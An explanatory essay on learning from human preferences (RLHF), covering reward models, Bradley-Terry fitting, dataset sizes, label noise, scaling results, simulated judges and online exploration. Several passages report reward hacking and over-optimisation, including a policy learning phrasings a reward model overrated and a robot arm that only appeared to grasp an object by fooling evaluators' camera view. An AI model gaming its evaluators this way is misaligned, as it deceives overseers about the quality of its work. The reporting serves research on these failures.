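# Real human data, sample efficiency and simulation in learning from human preferences

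## What does a human judgement teach a system, and what can run short?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of what it does. Most often, a person compares two of the system's outputs and picks the better one. A second model learns to predict those picks, and the system then trains against the predictions. Developers of chat assistants use RLHF because nobody has a formula for a good answer, but most people can tell which of two answers they prefer. A core intuition behind the method, according to *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's RLHF textbook, is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one.

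Human judgements take time and money to collect, so there may be too few of them. Learning algorithms may waste most of the information in each one. Or people may judge wrongly so often that collecting more judgements doesn't help. It matters which of these problems limits the method, because programs can now imitate environments, users and judges, and an imitation only helps if it supplies what is missing.

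### The training loop

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic collected human preferences for a language assistant roughly as follows. A paid crowdworker typed a message, the prompt, and the assistant produced two responses. The crowdworker picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. Each choice entered a dataset as a triple of prompt, preferred response and rejected response. The interface also recorded how strong each preference was, but the researchers discarded the weakest preferences and treated the rest as either-or choices.

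The researchers then fit a reward model to the triples, which takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. In the last step, the policy (here, the assistant itself) writes new responses, the reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. This step saves human effort because no person takes part in it, and the reward model can score any number of responses that nobody has read.

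Most developers also subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the model it started as. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as part of the standard method, along with an earlier stage in which the model learns from examples of good answers. They also describe a popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, which uses the same human input but fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

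### From choices to scores

To turn choices into scores, the reward model needs an assumption about how people choose. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If r_A and r_B are the scores of responses A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

The probability that A is preferred depends only on the gap between the two scores. With a gap of 1 in A's favour, it is 2.718 / (2.718 + 1), or about 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Chess ratings work the same way, and Bai and colleagues convert one unit of reward to about 174 Elo points.

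Fitting means searching for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Each comparison adds a loss equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the person's choice. If the model has A ahead by 1 and the person picks A, the loss is 0.31 and the fit widens the gap a little. If the person picks B instead, the loss is 1.31 and the fit pushes the scores in the other direction about 2.7 times as strongly. A comparison therefore changes the scores most when it contradicts the model's prediction, so a labeller's accidental choice can do real damage.

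Pairwise comparisons teach a system a relative scale. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that adding a constant to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 5 does not mean a response is good in any absolute sense. Lambert notes that the preferred response in the data may itself be wrong, just less wrong than the one beside it. The comparisons must also connect the responses to one another. If people compare responses only within two separate groups and never across them, the data cannot show which group is better.

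The formula can also be wrong about people's preferences. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by the same margin, no set of scores can reproduce those preferences. When each pair comes up equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same score, so it predicts an even split on every pair even though people had a clear preference in each. Pukdee and colleagues prove more generally that when the data don't fit the formula, training recovers the closest set of preferences that does, giving the most weight to the pairs people compared most often.

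### One comparison, at most one bit

A choice between two options has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) make this point about yes-or-no labels in *Beyond Labels*, and it also applies to comparisons. Most comparisons carry less than one bit. When the predicted chance of one answer is 73%, the answer carries 0.84 bits on average; at 95%, it carries 0.29. Part of that is noise in the person's answer, which teaches the system nothing about the goal.

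A "tie" button raises the maximum information per answer to about 1.6 bits, and richer questions raise it further, but they take people longer. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues tested this trade-off on sorting words into positive and negative. A plain label took people about 4.4 seconds. Picking the most extreme of four words and labelling it took 6.5 seconds and could yield up to 3 bits. Simulated annotators, built from crowdsourced data, needed 1,310 plain labels or 468 of the richer answers to bring a classifier to 75% accuracy. At human speed, that is about 95 minutes of plain labelling or 51 minutes of richer answers. The gain is almost threefold per question but not quite twofold per minute.

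### What 900 comparisons bought

The modern form of the method goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind. The researchers trained policies to control simulated robots and play Atari games without access to the score. A person watched two clips of the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one, which took three to five seconds on average. Three processes ran at once: the policy acted and learned from the predicted reward, a program picked pairs of clips for the person, and the reward model updated on the answers so far. The reward model rated a clip by the sum of the predicted rewards at each moment in it. Because people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious, the researchers assumed that they answer at random 10% of the time, which meant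 that no predicted probability could rise above 95%.

The numbers of human labels were small even for 2017:

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 per task | Mostly close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Mixed: level with the true reward or above it on some games, a failure on Qbert |
| Backflip by a one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
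| A two-legged robot running on one leg | 800 | Learned |
| Driving level with other cars in the game Enduro | about 1,300 | Learned, with some confusion when the background changed |

The human comparisons covered only a tiny fraction of the policy's own experience. An Atari run lasted 50 million timesteps, and 5,500 comparisons of two 25-step clips cover at most 275,000 of them, about half of one percent. Christiano and colleagues put the share at less than 1%, and at about 0.1% in the abstract of the conference version. For the backflip, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports under an hour of a person's time and about 70 hours of simulated experience.

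Christiano and colleagues could check how good their human labels were because their benchmark tasks had a true reward, which they had hidden from the policy. They ran the same training with computed labels, where a program always chose the clip with the higher true reward. On the robotics tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as computed ones to equally efficient. On most Atari games, human labels did about as well as computed ones or slightly worse, and often matched runs that used 40% fewer computed labels. The researchers suspected that the shortfall came from labelling errors, disagreement between contractors, and contractors working in bursts, which concentrated their labels in a few stretches of training.

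In two cases the people did better than the program. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the instructions told labellers to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this turned out to be useful guidance on the way to walking. In Enduro, labellers rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car, whereas the game pays only for the overtaking itself, which a policy rarely manages by chance. A computed label is perfectly accurate about the score and may still be a worse teacher than a person who can see where the behaviour is heading. (Some caution is in order here: each human result comes from a single run, while the computed ones average three or five, and an author did the labelling on two of the robotics tasks.)

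### Three inputs

By OpenAI's count, the backflip took 900 bits of feedback, which is 113 bytes, or about the length of one sentence. Nobody could specify the joint movements of a backflip in one sentence, but the labellers' answers only had to convey what counts as a backflip. The policy learned how to do one by trying for 70 simulated hours.

Besides judgements of which outcomes are good, training needs situations to act in, such as prompts for an assistant, road scenes for a car or starting positions for a robot. It also needs experience of what actions lead to, such as whether the robot falls over or how the user replies. Any of the three can run short while the others are plentiful, and which one runs short depends on the domain.

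Christiano and colleagues could easily get situations and experience because a physics simulator supplied both much faster than real time. A physical robot would have needed 70 hours of practice, with repeated falls, to learn the same backflip. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, name clinical trials and autonomous systems among the fields where gathering experience can be too slow, expensive or dangerous to do at scale. A language assistant can easily generate one more response, but good prompts can run out. Bai and colleagues had 137,000 prompts from their human dataset and used a large language model to write 369,000 more, showing it about ten good human queries at a time. They found that training was roughly as sample-efficient on the generated prompts as on the human ones, and they used a mix of both.

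The inputs also depend on one another. In a test with computed labels, Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start of training, and the results were poor. The policy moved on to behaviour that the early clips didn't contain, and the reward model had captured only part of the goal. In Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same rally endlessly. The number of labels was about the same as before, but too few of them covered the policy's current behaviour. Lambert lists this need for judgements on the current model's own outputs as one of the two main difficulties with preference data today, along with the cost and complexity of collecting it.

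### Finding the input that binds

Data is scarce when there is less of it than the learning algorithm needs to reach the desired accuracy. Chen and colleagues call the amount needed the sample complexity, meaning the minimum number of samples that guarantees, with high probability, an error below a chosen threshold. Sample efficiency is how much a system improves per human judgement or per unit of real experience. A more sample-efficient algorithm needs less data to reach the same accuracy, so it can end a scarcity without new labels.

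Several inputs can be scarce at once, so scarcity alone doesn't settle what to spend money on. A more useful guide is the binding constraint, the input whose increase would improve the result most for its cost if the others were held fixed. Researchers can find it by changing one input at a time and comparing each gain with its cost.

Christiano and colleagues ran much of this test for labels. On the robotics tasks, they trained with 350, 700 and 1,400 computed labels and kept all other settings the same. With 700 labels, the policies nearly matched those trained on the true reward. With 1,400, they did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit for behaviour that usually leads up to success. Labels beyond 700 therefore added little. The team also calculated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and about $36 in labour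 for 5,000 labels at the US minimum wage. An algorithm that needed half the labels would have saved $18 out of $61. They concluded that further savings on labels were already bringing diminishing returns. That holds for short clips of simple games, which anyone can judge in a few seconds. Comparing two long legal answers has a different cost, so the test would have to be repeated for that task.

Bai and colleagues compared two assistants trained on the same number of labels. They trained the first on about 44,000 comparisons of responses from their early models. For the second, a third of the comparisons came from those models and the rest from later, better ones, including policies that the team retrained about once a week. All other settings were the same, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the second assistant. At that dataset size, the choice of which responses people judged made a real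 difference. However, the pool of crowdworkers changed over the project, and Bai and colleagues thought that its quality had probably improved, so the later labels may also have been more accurate. The comparison also doesn't account for the resources used in the weekly retraining.

### Environment, user, judge

When an input runs short, a program may be able to supply it. People tend to call all such programs "simulation", but there are three quite different kinds. A simulated environment produces the consequences of actions, as a physics engine does for a robot. A simulated user produces what a person would ask or reply. A simulated judge produces a verdict on which output is better.

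Christiano and colleagues simulated the environment in every experiment, but simulated the judge only in the runs with computed labels. Their tasks, such as teaching a robot to do backflips, had no user to simulate. Bai and colleagues simulated one part of the user, the messages that prompt a response, and had people make the comparisons. Even there, the reward model acted as a simulated judge and did most of the judging. Every RLHF system with a reward model trains against an imitation of its human judges, so the open question is how much human judgement is needed to train that imitation. The mathematics is the same whether the judge is human or simulated. Chi and colleagues write of an "oracle" that compares two answers and may be a human labeller or a scoring model. According to Lambert, the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models is not public.

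The user and the judge are especially easy to confuse because the same crowdworker was both in Bai and colleagues' setup. Lambert relays a question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who wrote the prompt should also judge the answers, since people may reward a model for agreeing with them. But splitting the roles also has a drawback, because a conversation of several turns needs someone who picks a response and continues right away.

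The three are worth keeping apart because improving one can't repair a fault in another. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. More practice would have made the robot better at this, and a more faithful environment would have changed nothing, because the problem was that the evaluators couldn't judge depth on a flat screen. The researchers solved it by adding thick white lines to the scene so that the evaluators could see how far away the gripper was.

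## How much human feedback do systems use, and does more of it help?

The robot learned a single trick, the backflip, from 900 comparisons. A chat assistant has to handle almost any request, so its developers collect many more. The table gives the sizes of eight datasets, with figures from Bai and colleagues and three later papers: *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* by Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), *WorldPM* by Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) and *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026).

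| Year | Dataset | Comparisons | Who or what judged | Count from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Summaries of Reddit posts | 64,000 | People | Shen, Sharma and Qin |
| 2021 | WebGPT, a question-answering model | 16,000 | People | Shen, Sharma and Qin |
| 2022 | Anthropic's assistant | 162,000 | Crowdworkers | Bai and colleagues |
| 2023 | Llama 2, Meta's language model | 2.9 million | Mostly people | Shen, Sharma and Qin |
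| 2023 | UltraFeedback | about 100,000 | An AI model | Wang and colleagues |
| 2024 | HelpSteer2 | about 7,000 | Trained annotators | Wang and colleagues |
| 2025 | WorldPM | about 15 million | Votes by forum users | Wang and colleagues |
| 2026 | Largest training set in a scaling study | 300,000 | A large reward model | Aouad and colleagues |

Anthropic's total consists of 118,000 comparisons about helpfulness and 44,000 in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful responses and marked the worse one. About 20 crowdworkers had produced roughly 80% of the data when Bai and colleagues reviewed the most prolific contributors.

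All of these datasets are tiny compared with the text used in pretraining, when a language model learns to predict the next word. Shen, Sharma and Qin describe the gap as vast. At one bit per answer, the human choices used to train Llama 2's reward model come to at most 360 kilobytes, about the size of a short novel in plain text.

Prices are harder to find than counts. Shen, Sharma and Qin found that the technical reports on leading models stress the quality of preference data but give "little to no details" about it. Christiano and colleagues' Atari labels each took a few seconds, which costs about 0.7 cents at the US minimum wage. A ten-minute comparison costs $1.21 at the same wage, and specialists charge far more.

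### What a doubling buys

The usual measure of a reward model is its accuracy on comparisons that it didn't see in training: how often it gives the higher score to the response that the person picked. A coin toss gets 50%. For their helpfulness data, Bai and colleagues fitted this formula:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / (8 × 10⁴))

P is the number of parameters in the reward model (the numbers adjusted during training), and D is the number of comparisons. With 100 billion parameters and 80,000 comparisons, both logarithms are zero and the accuracy is 72%.

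The gain from doubling D depends on the base of the logarithm, which Bai and colleagues don't state. Doubling adds 1.04 percentage points (0.015 × 0.693) if the logarithm is natural, or 0.45 points if it is base 10. The natural logarithm is much more likely, because it is the convention in this field and gives nearly the same gain as an independent estimate from the 2020 summarisation data. Shen, Sharma and Qin report that each doubling of that data raised accuracy by 1.1%, up to about 65,000 comparisons.

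At one point of accuracy per doubling, the first extra point takes 80,000 new comparisons, the next 160,000 and the one after that 320,000. Four doublings, to 1.28 million comparisons, would bring accuracy to about 76%. Reaching 80% would take nearly 17 million, if the formula held that far beyond Bai and colleagues' data.

The formula can also help in deciding whether to spend money on labels or on a larger reward model. Doubling the parameters adds about half a point, so doubling the data helps as much as using a model 4.4 times the size. This ratio is the same for either base. The formula doesn't apply to every kind of data, though. On the summarisation comparisons, Bai and colleagues saw an abrupt change in behaviour between 200 million and 13 billion parameters, and no simple formula fitted.

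The gain from more data varies by dataset. Shen, Sharma and Qin trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on growing portions of four public datasets. The largest gains, 2.4 to 4.7% per doubling of the data, came from SafeRLHF, a dataset about safe and unsafe responses. On all four datasets, the larger models gained less from each doubling. But Llama 2's developers still saw improvement at 2.9 million comparisons.

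### Noisy labels put a ceiling on accuracy

A reward model can't predict when a person will pick the worse response by mistake. Suppose every pair has a better response and each person picks it with probability q, independently of everyone else. Even a perfect reward model would then match a person's label only with probability q.

The probability q that a person's label is right can't be observed directly, but how often two people agree gives a rough estimate of it. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability q² + (1 − q)². For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, Shen, Sharma and Qin quote 73% agreement between annotators. That makes q about 84%, so no reward model could score above 84% on such labels. Bai and colleagues found only about 63% agreement between their own researchers and the crowdworkers, which puts q near 76%. Their reward model's 72%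 accuracy may therefore be close to the maximum of about 76%.

These ceilings are approximate. The 63% is based on about 320 comparisons, which Bai and colleagues suspected were unrepresentative. Two people can also make the same mistake, so their agreement can overstate their accuracy. And sometimes people want different things, so no single response is better for everyone.

Label noise also makes progress look smaller than it is. If a reward model finds the better response with probability a, and a label is correct with probability q, the model's measured accuracy is aq + (1 − a)(1 − q). A real gain of one point therefore raises measured accuracy by only 2q − 1 points, or about half a point at q = 76%. A measured gain of one point per doubling of the data could reflect a real gain of about two.

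Shen, Sharma and Qin tested how noise in training data affects reward models by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in a random share of the comparisons. With 30% swapped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, and the researchers concluded that performance is unaffected until 30 to 40% of labels are wrong. That seems too generous for the worst case, a 7-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's data. If its best accuracy was near the 72% that Anthropic measured, it fell to about 57%, when guessing would get 50%.

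In most cases, however, the models held up well because random label swaps usually leave the majority preference intact. If 90% of people prefer A to B and a program swaps 30% of the labels at random, 66% of the recorded choices still favour A. The reward model becomes less confident but seldom changes which response it scores higher, and accuracy depends only on that order. This applies only to random errors; if labellers share a bias, collecting more labels reinforces that bias in the model.

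### More of the same, or something new

The accuracies so far come from test comparisons that resemble the training data, but developers also need reward models to handle requests nobody foresaw. Shen, Sharma and Qin therefore tested their reward models on RewardBench, a public benchmark covering chat, reasoning and safety. For most datasets and most kinds of task, training on more data from the same set didn't improve the results, and sometimes made them worse. The dataset's content mattered more than its size. Training on 10,000 comparisons from SafeRLHF gave better results than training on 140,000 from Anthropic's set. Shen, Sharma and Qin recommend that anyone who publishes a preference dataset report how much better a reward model performs when trained on the whole set than on 10 to 25% of it.

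A larger dataset can contain more prompts or more judgements per prompt, and the two aren't equally useful. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) compared them using 11,000 mathematics questions. Sampling 5 solutions to every question gives 55,000 examples, and so does sampling 40 solutions to an eighth of the questions. For datasets of equal size, reward models trained on more questions were consistently better at picking out correct solutions. Accuracy rose almost linearly with the number of questions. The labels recorded whether a solution was correct, which a program can check, so the same may not hold for matters of taste.

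Wang and colleagues, at Alibaba and Fudan University, tried sheer volume. They took questions from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, and paired answers to the same question that had different net votes. That produced about 15 million pairs without any paid labelling. They trained reward models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, using each pair once, and measured the loss (the penalty for poor predictions from the Bradley-Terry fit) on test sets from elsewhere. The results fell into three groups:

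| Test | What the reward model must do | Effect of more training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Reject a well-written response that is wrong, incomplete or off the topic | Loss fell steadily at every model size |
| Objective | Pick the correct answer in mathematics, code or factual knowledge | Steady improvement at 72 billion parameters, mixed at 7 billion, none at 1.5 billion |
| Subjective | Predict the choices of website visitors, trained annotators or GPT-4 | No improvement at any size, and sometimes a rising loss |

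Wang and colleagues suspect that style explains part of the failure on subjective tests. Early in training, the model got 82% of pairs right when forum users had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% when they had preferred the shorter one. With more data, it relied less on length. Many people and AI judges like long answers, so a reward model that stops rewarding length can score lower on subjective tests while getting better at everything else.

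A second experiment supports this. A smaller model wrote 256 responses to each prompt, and the reward model chose one. AI judges then rated the choices on two benchmarks. On Alpaca Eval, the 72-billion-parameter reward model did best after only 0.6 million training pairs. On Arena Hard, it kept improving until 10 million. The Arena Hard judge is told to value concise answers, whereas the Alpaca Eval judge is only asked which output is best. So the point at which more data stops helping can depend on how the responses are judged.

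However, style can't be the whole explanation. When Wang and colleagues statistically corrected the scores for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model overtook the 7-billion-parameter one, but more training pairs still didn't help, for reasons they leave open.

Training on the votes before ordinary preference data helped, most of all when that data was scarce. With HelpSteer2's 7,000 comparisons, it raised the largest model's accuracy on website visitors' choices from 64.8% to 66.7%. With 800,000 comparisons from another collection, RLHFlow, accuracy rose from 68.1% to 68.9%. The 800,000 comparisons alone beat 7,000 comparisons plus 15 million votes, so the free votes replaced some of the more relevant data, but far from all of it.

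### The policy gains less than the reward model

A better reward model does not necessarily produce a much better policy, and the policy is what people use. Hou and colleagues collected more than 200,000 prompts and trained a 9-billion-parameter policy on them while tracking its results on reasoning benchmarks. The reward rose throughout training, but the benchmark results improved quickly at the start and then hardly changed.

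Using more computing power in other ways also brought modest gains. Before this training, the policy averaged 50.7% over five benchmarks. With four responses per prompt and a 9-billion-parameter reward model, it reached 52.3%. A 32-billion-parameter reward model raised this to 53.5%, and sampling 16 responses instead of four added only another 0.1 points. Larger policies benefited less. With the same 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one. Hou and colleagues advise collecting as much varied data as possible for the reward model, but only a moderate number of good prompts for the policy.

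In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) got a similar result on a larger scale and looked for the reason. Adding 5 million prompts to their original 1 million did not improve the policy. Its test scores peaked at around 3,500 training steps and then declined.

Their reward model compared each response with a reference, which was a known correct answer for reasoning tasks and the best of several earlier responses for other tasks. A score above 0.5 meant that the reward model judged the new response better. About 90% of the new prompts got scores above 0.5, but when the researchers read the responses, many were worse than the reference. The policy had learned phrasings that the reward model overrated, a failure known as reward hacking. This was more frequent and severe at higher scores.

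The team then kept only the 10% of prompts with the lowest scores, where the policy still had something to learn and was less able to exploit the reward model. They combined these with the original prompts and started training with code and mathematics, where wrong responses can be caught by running a program or checking against a known answer. The resulting policy beat one trained on the original prompts by 1.1 points on one of their test sets. This improvement is small, but using the 5 million prompts without selection had brought no improvement.

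### A reward model in the person's place

To see reward hacking, Shen, Liu and colleagues had to read responses themselves. Measuring it precisely would be expensive, because it would take new human judgements at every stage of training for many policies. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by simulating the judge. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, trained on real human comparisons, and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. They used 90,000 of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised a policy against a proxy. Because the gold model can score any response at almost no cost, they could check at each point whether the policy was also improving by the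 gold score.

As the policy was optimised against the proxy, it got better at first and then worse, while its proxy score kept rising. This is called over-optimisation, and it happens because the proxy has errors and optimising harder for high scores exploits more of them.

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of searching by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which says how far the policy's probabilities have moved from where they started. They tested two kinds of search. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n, leaves the policy alone, samples n responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

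best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the true reward rises at the start, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce it. Under best-of-n, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula with n up to 1,000 and then confirmed it with n up to 60,000.

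More comparisons raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. To test whether small datasets fail because training is too short, the researchers trained on the same data four times. This made no difference to the gold score, whereas four times as much new data helped substantially. Penalising drift from the starting model had no measurable benefit over stopping earlier, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

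The same thing happens in training on human labels. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, fitted a separate reward model to each half and trained a policy against one of them. The two models' scores for the policy's progress agreed for roughly 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training scored the policy higher than the other did. This test can detect errors peculiar to one half of the data, but not mistakes that the labellers made in both halves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that methods without a separate reward model, such as direct preference optimization, also follow the same curve when GPT-4 judges quality.

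Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues looked for one with a newer version of the set-up, in which the gold model has 70 billion parameters and the proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They used a fixed policy to generate 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and formed 300 pairs per prompt. The training sets ranged from 600 comparisons from two prompts to 300,000 from all 1,000. They then used each proxy to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, choosing the number of candidates that gave the highest gold score.

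The best achievable gold score grew in line with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, against 57% for a straight line in M. Log M without the square root explained 99.0%, which is too close to tell the two curves apart at this size. With the larger proxies and exact labels, the square root fitted significantly better. By this curve, going from 150,000 to 300,000 comparisons contributed only about 10% of the total rise between 600 and 300,000.

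Aouad and colleagues also have a theoretical reason to expect this shape. They model the quality of responses as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses, and only a fraction p of those suit a given prompt. The labels can at best reveal which of these is the finest, and the best of many draws improves slowly: on average it lies 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for 10 draws, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. If K is the KL divergence that the policy may use, its gain can't exceed

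σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. A policy that isn't allowed to move far can't make use of a large dataset, and when the dataset is small, a policy that moves further mostly exploits the proxy's errors. The paper concludes that developers should let K grow in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data.

In the theory, the draws are independent, so comparing two responses gives no information about a third. Real reward models generalise, for example from a few insults to rudeness in general, so in principle they could beat this limit. The curve still fits in experiments, but so far these have covered only a simulated judge and selection among ready-made responses. Aouad and colleagues propose testing human preferences and actual policy training next.

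### Why a curve goes flat

If accuracy stops improving as data is added, that is only weak evidence of bad labels. In the main gold-model runs of Aouad and colleagues, every label was correct by definition, and the curve still flattened. When they drew the labels at random according to the score gaps, 33.6% of them changed, but the curve kept much the same shape. Even a perfect copy of the gold model would be only 66% accurate on labels that noisy. Better evidence would come from having several people judge each test pair and scoring the reward model against the majority. HelpSteer2's labels come from several annotators with a check for consensus, and Wang and colleagues saw no improvement on them either, so noise alone is unlikely to explain their flat subjective results.

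The effect of narrow prompts is easier to detect, by holding the number of labels fixed and varying how many prompts they cover, as Hou and colleagues did for mathematics. In the experiments by Aouad and colleagues, each new prompt added 300 comparisons, so the curve doesn't show whether the extra prompts or the extra comparisons helped.

A weak algorithm produces less improvement than the same data could support. Hou and colleagues found signs of this. Using the reward model to choose the best of several responses improved results far more than training the policy on that reward model did, so the reward model could be used to pick out better answers than the policy learned to give. This comparison favours selection, which generates many responses for each one it keeps. Swapping one standard reinforcement learning algorithm for another made almost no difference, but that only rules out a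 fault specific to one of them.

The flat policy curves don't show whether more human judgements would help. Hou and colleagues and Shen, Liu and colleagues both added prompts for the policy while keeping the human judgements behind the reward model fixed, and found that the extra prompts didn't help much. Testing the effect of more judgements requires training a new reward model for each amount of human data, and a new policy against each reward model. Gao and colleagues ran that experiment, and the policies did improve with more comparisons, but a gold model stood in for the human judges.

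## How far can a better learning algorithm stretch each human judgement?

Most of the datasets described so far were collected without regard to which choices the reward model could already predict. A labeller could spend ten minutes comparing two answers when the model would have predicted the choice correctly. A better algorithm can select more informative comparisons and learn more from each judgement.

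### Uncertain answers and informative answers

Suppose two reward functions are equally likely to describe what people want. For one pair of responses, the first function gives a 90% chance that a person picks A, and the second gives 10%. The overall chance of A is then 50%, so the person's choice carries a full bit. Some of that is noise in the person's answer, and the rest is information about which function is right:

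information gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

H is the entropy, the average number of bits in an answer with the given odds. Here the gain is 1 − 0.47, or about 0.53 bits. If both functions predict 90%, the gain is zero whichever response the person picks.

A comparison can be just as useless when its outcome is uncertain. If both functions predict 50%, the answer can't favour one over the other. Predictions of 60% and 40% yield only 0.03 bits, about an eighteenth of the gain from 90% and 10%. The most informative pairs are those on which plausible reward functions disagree strongly. An ordinary reward model can't identify them, because it gives only one score per response. When it predicts 50%, people may be evenly split, or the model may never have trained on anything similar.

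### From offline to online learning

At Google DeepMind, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, tested how much a better algorithm could save. They started from a Gemma language model with 9 billion parameters, which had already learned from examples of good answers. They had 200,000 training prompts, with one comparison per prompt, and tried four methods:

| Method | Responses that the judge compares | When the models change |
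|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | Two from the starting model | After all the choices are in |
| Periodic RLHF | Two from the latest retrained policy | After every 25,600 choices, training again from the start |
| Online RLHF | Two picked at random from 16 by the current policy | After every 64 choices |
| Information-directed exploration | The two of those 16 on which the reward estimates disagree most | After every 64 choices |

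With the offline method, the policy soon writes responses unlike any that the judge compared. The same problem spoiled the Atari runs whose labels were all collected at the start. Periodic RLHF, which resembles Anthropic's weekly retraining, works better with shorter periods, but every round requires training both models again. The online methods avoid this retraining by making small adjustments to the existing models.

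Online training had a fault of its own: after some number of batches, performance collapsed. Asghari and colleagues fixed this by changing the signal that tells the policy how much to raise or lower the probability of a response Y, which it has compared with another response Y′:

signal = P(Y preferred to Y′) − ½ + ε

If the reward model gives Y a 70% chance and ε is zero, the signal is +0.2 for Y and −0.2 for Y′. The team added a small positive ε, which they call an affirmative nudge. An ε of 0.05, for example, would change the signals to +0.25 and −0.15. With the nudge, performance kept improving. Keeping an earlier version of the policy or slowing down the learning also avoided the collapse, but with worse results. Asghari and colleagues show that the nudge works but don't explain why. One plausible reason is that lowering the probability of one response raises that of others, including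 bad ones the policy has never tried, whereas raising it favours responses the policy already writes.

The online methods also get more training out of each choice. For every 64 choices, the policy trains on 256 pairs. The judge has compared 64 of these, and the reward model supplies the other 192 by matching responses from the top of its ranking with responses from the bottom. When the team removed the reward model and updated the policy directly from the choices, the results were somewhat better than offline RLHF but well short of the full online method.

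### A hundred estimates of the reward

The fourth method needs a measure of the reward model's uncertainty. Asghari and colleagues attached 100 extra "heads" to the model, small networks that each add their own correction to the main score. Each head has a part with fixed random weights and a part that learns from the choices. Training brings the 100 predictions together where the choices so far settle a question, while the random parts keep them apart elsewhere. All the heads share one underlying language model, so they add well under 5% to its size.

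The 16 responses to a prompt form 120 possible pairs. For each pair, the heads give 100 estimates of the chance that the judge will prefer the first response, and the program sends the judge the pair whose estimates have the largest variance. Variance is a good stand-in for information gain here. It is 0.16 for predictions of 90% and 10%, 0.01 for 60% and 40%, and zero whenever the heads agree, even if they agree on 50%.

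One prompt asked whether a remark about the water in vegetables was positive or negative. The lowest-variance pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral." The first two give the same answer, so a choice between them could only show which wording someone prefers.

### Ten times fewer choices, from a simulated judge

Asghari and colleagues measured the win rate, which is the average probability over 1,000 new prompts that the judge prefers the trained policy's response to the starting model's. Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the win rate that the offline method reached with 200,000. If each choice took a person ten minutes at the US minimum wage, this would reduce the labour cost from about $242,000 to about $24,000.

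But a reward model made all of these choices, not people. It was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. It scored both responses and then drew a choice at random with the Bradley-Terry probabilities. Asghari and colleagues argue that because the reward model is much larger than the policy, its preferences are complex enough for the results to have a good chance of carrying over to people. That is a reasonable argument against the worry that the task was too simple.

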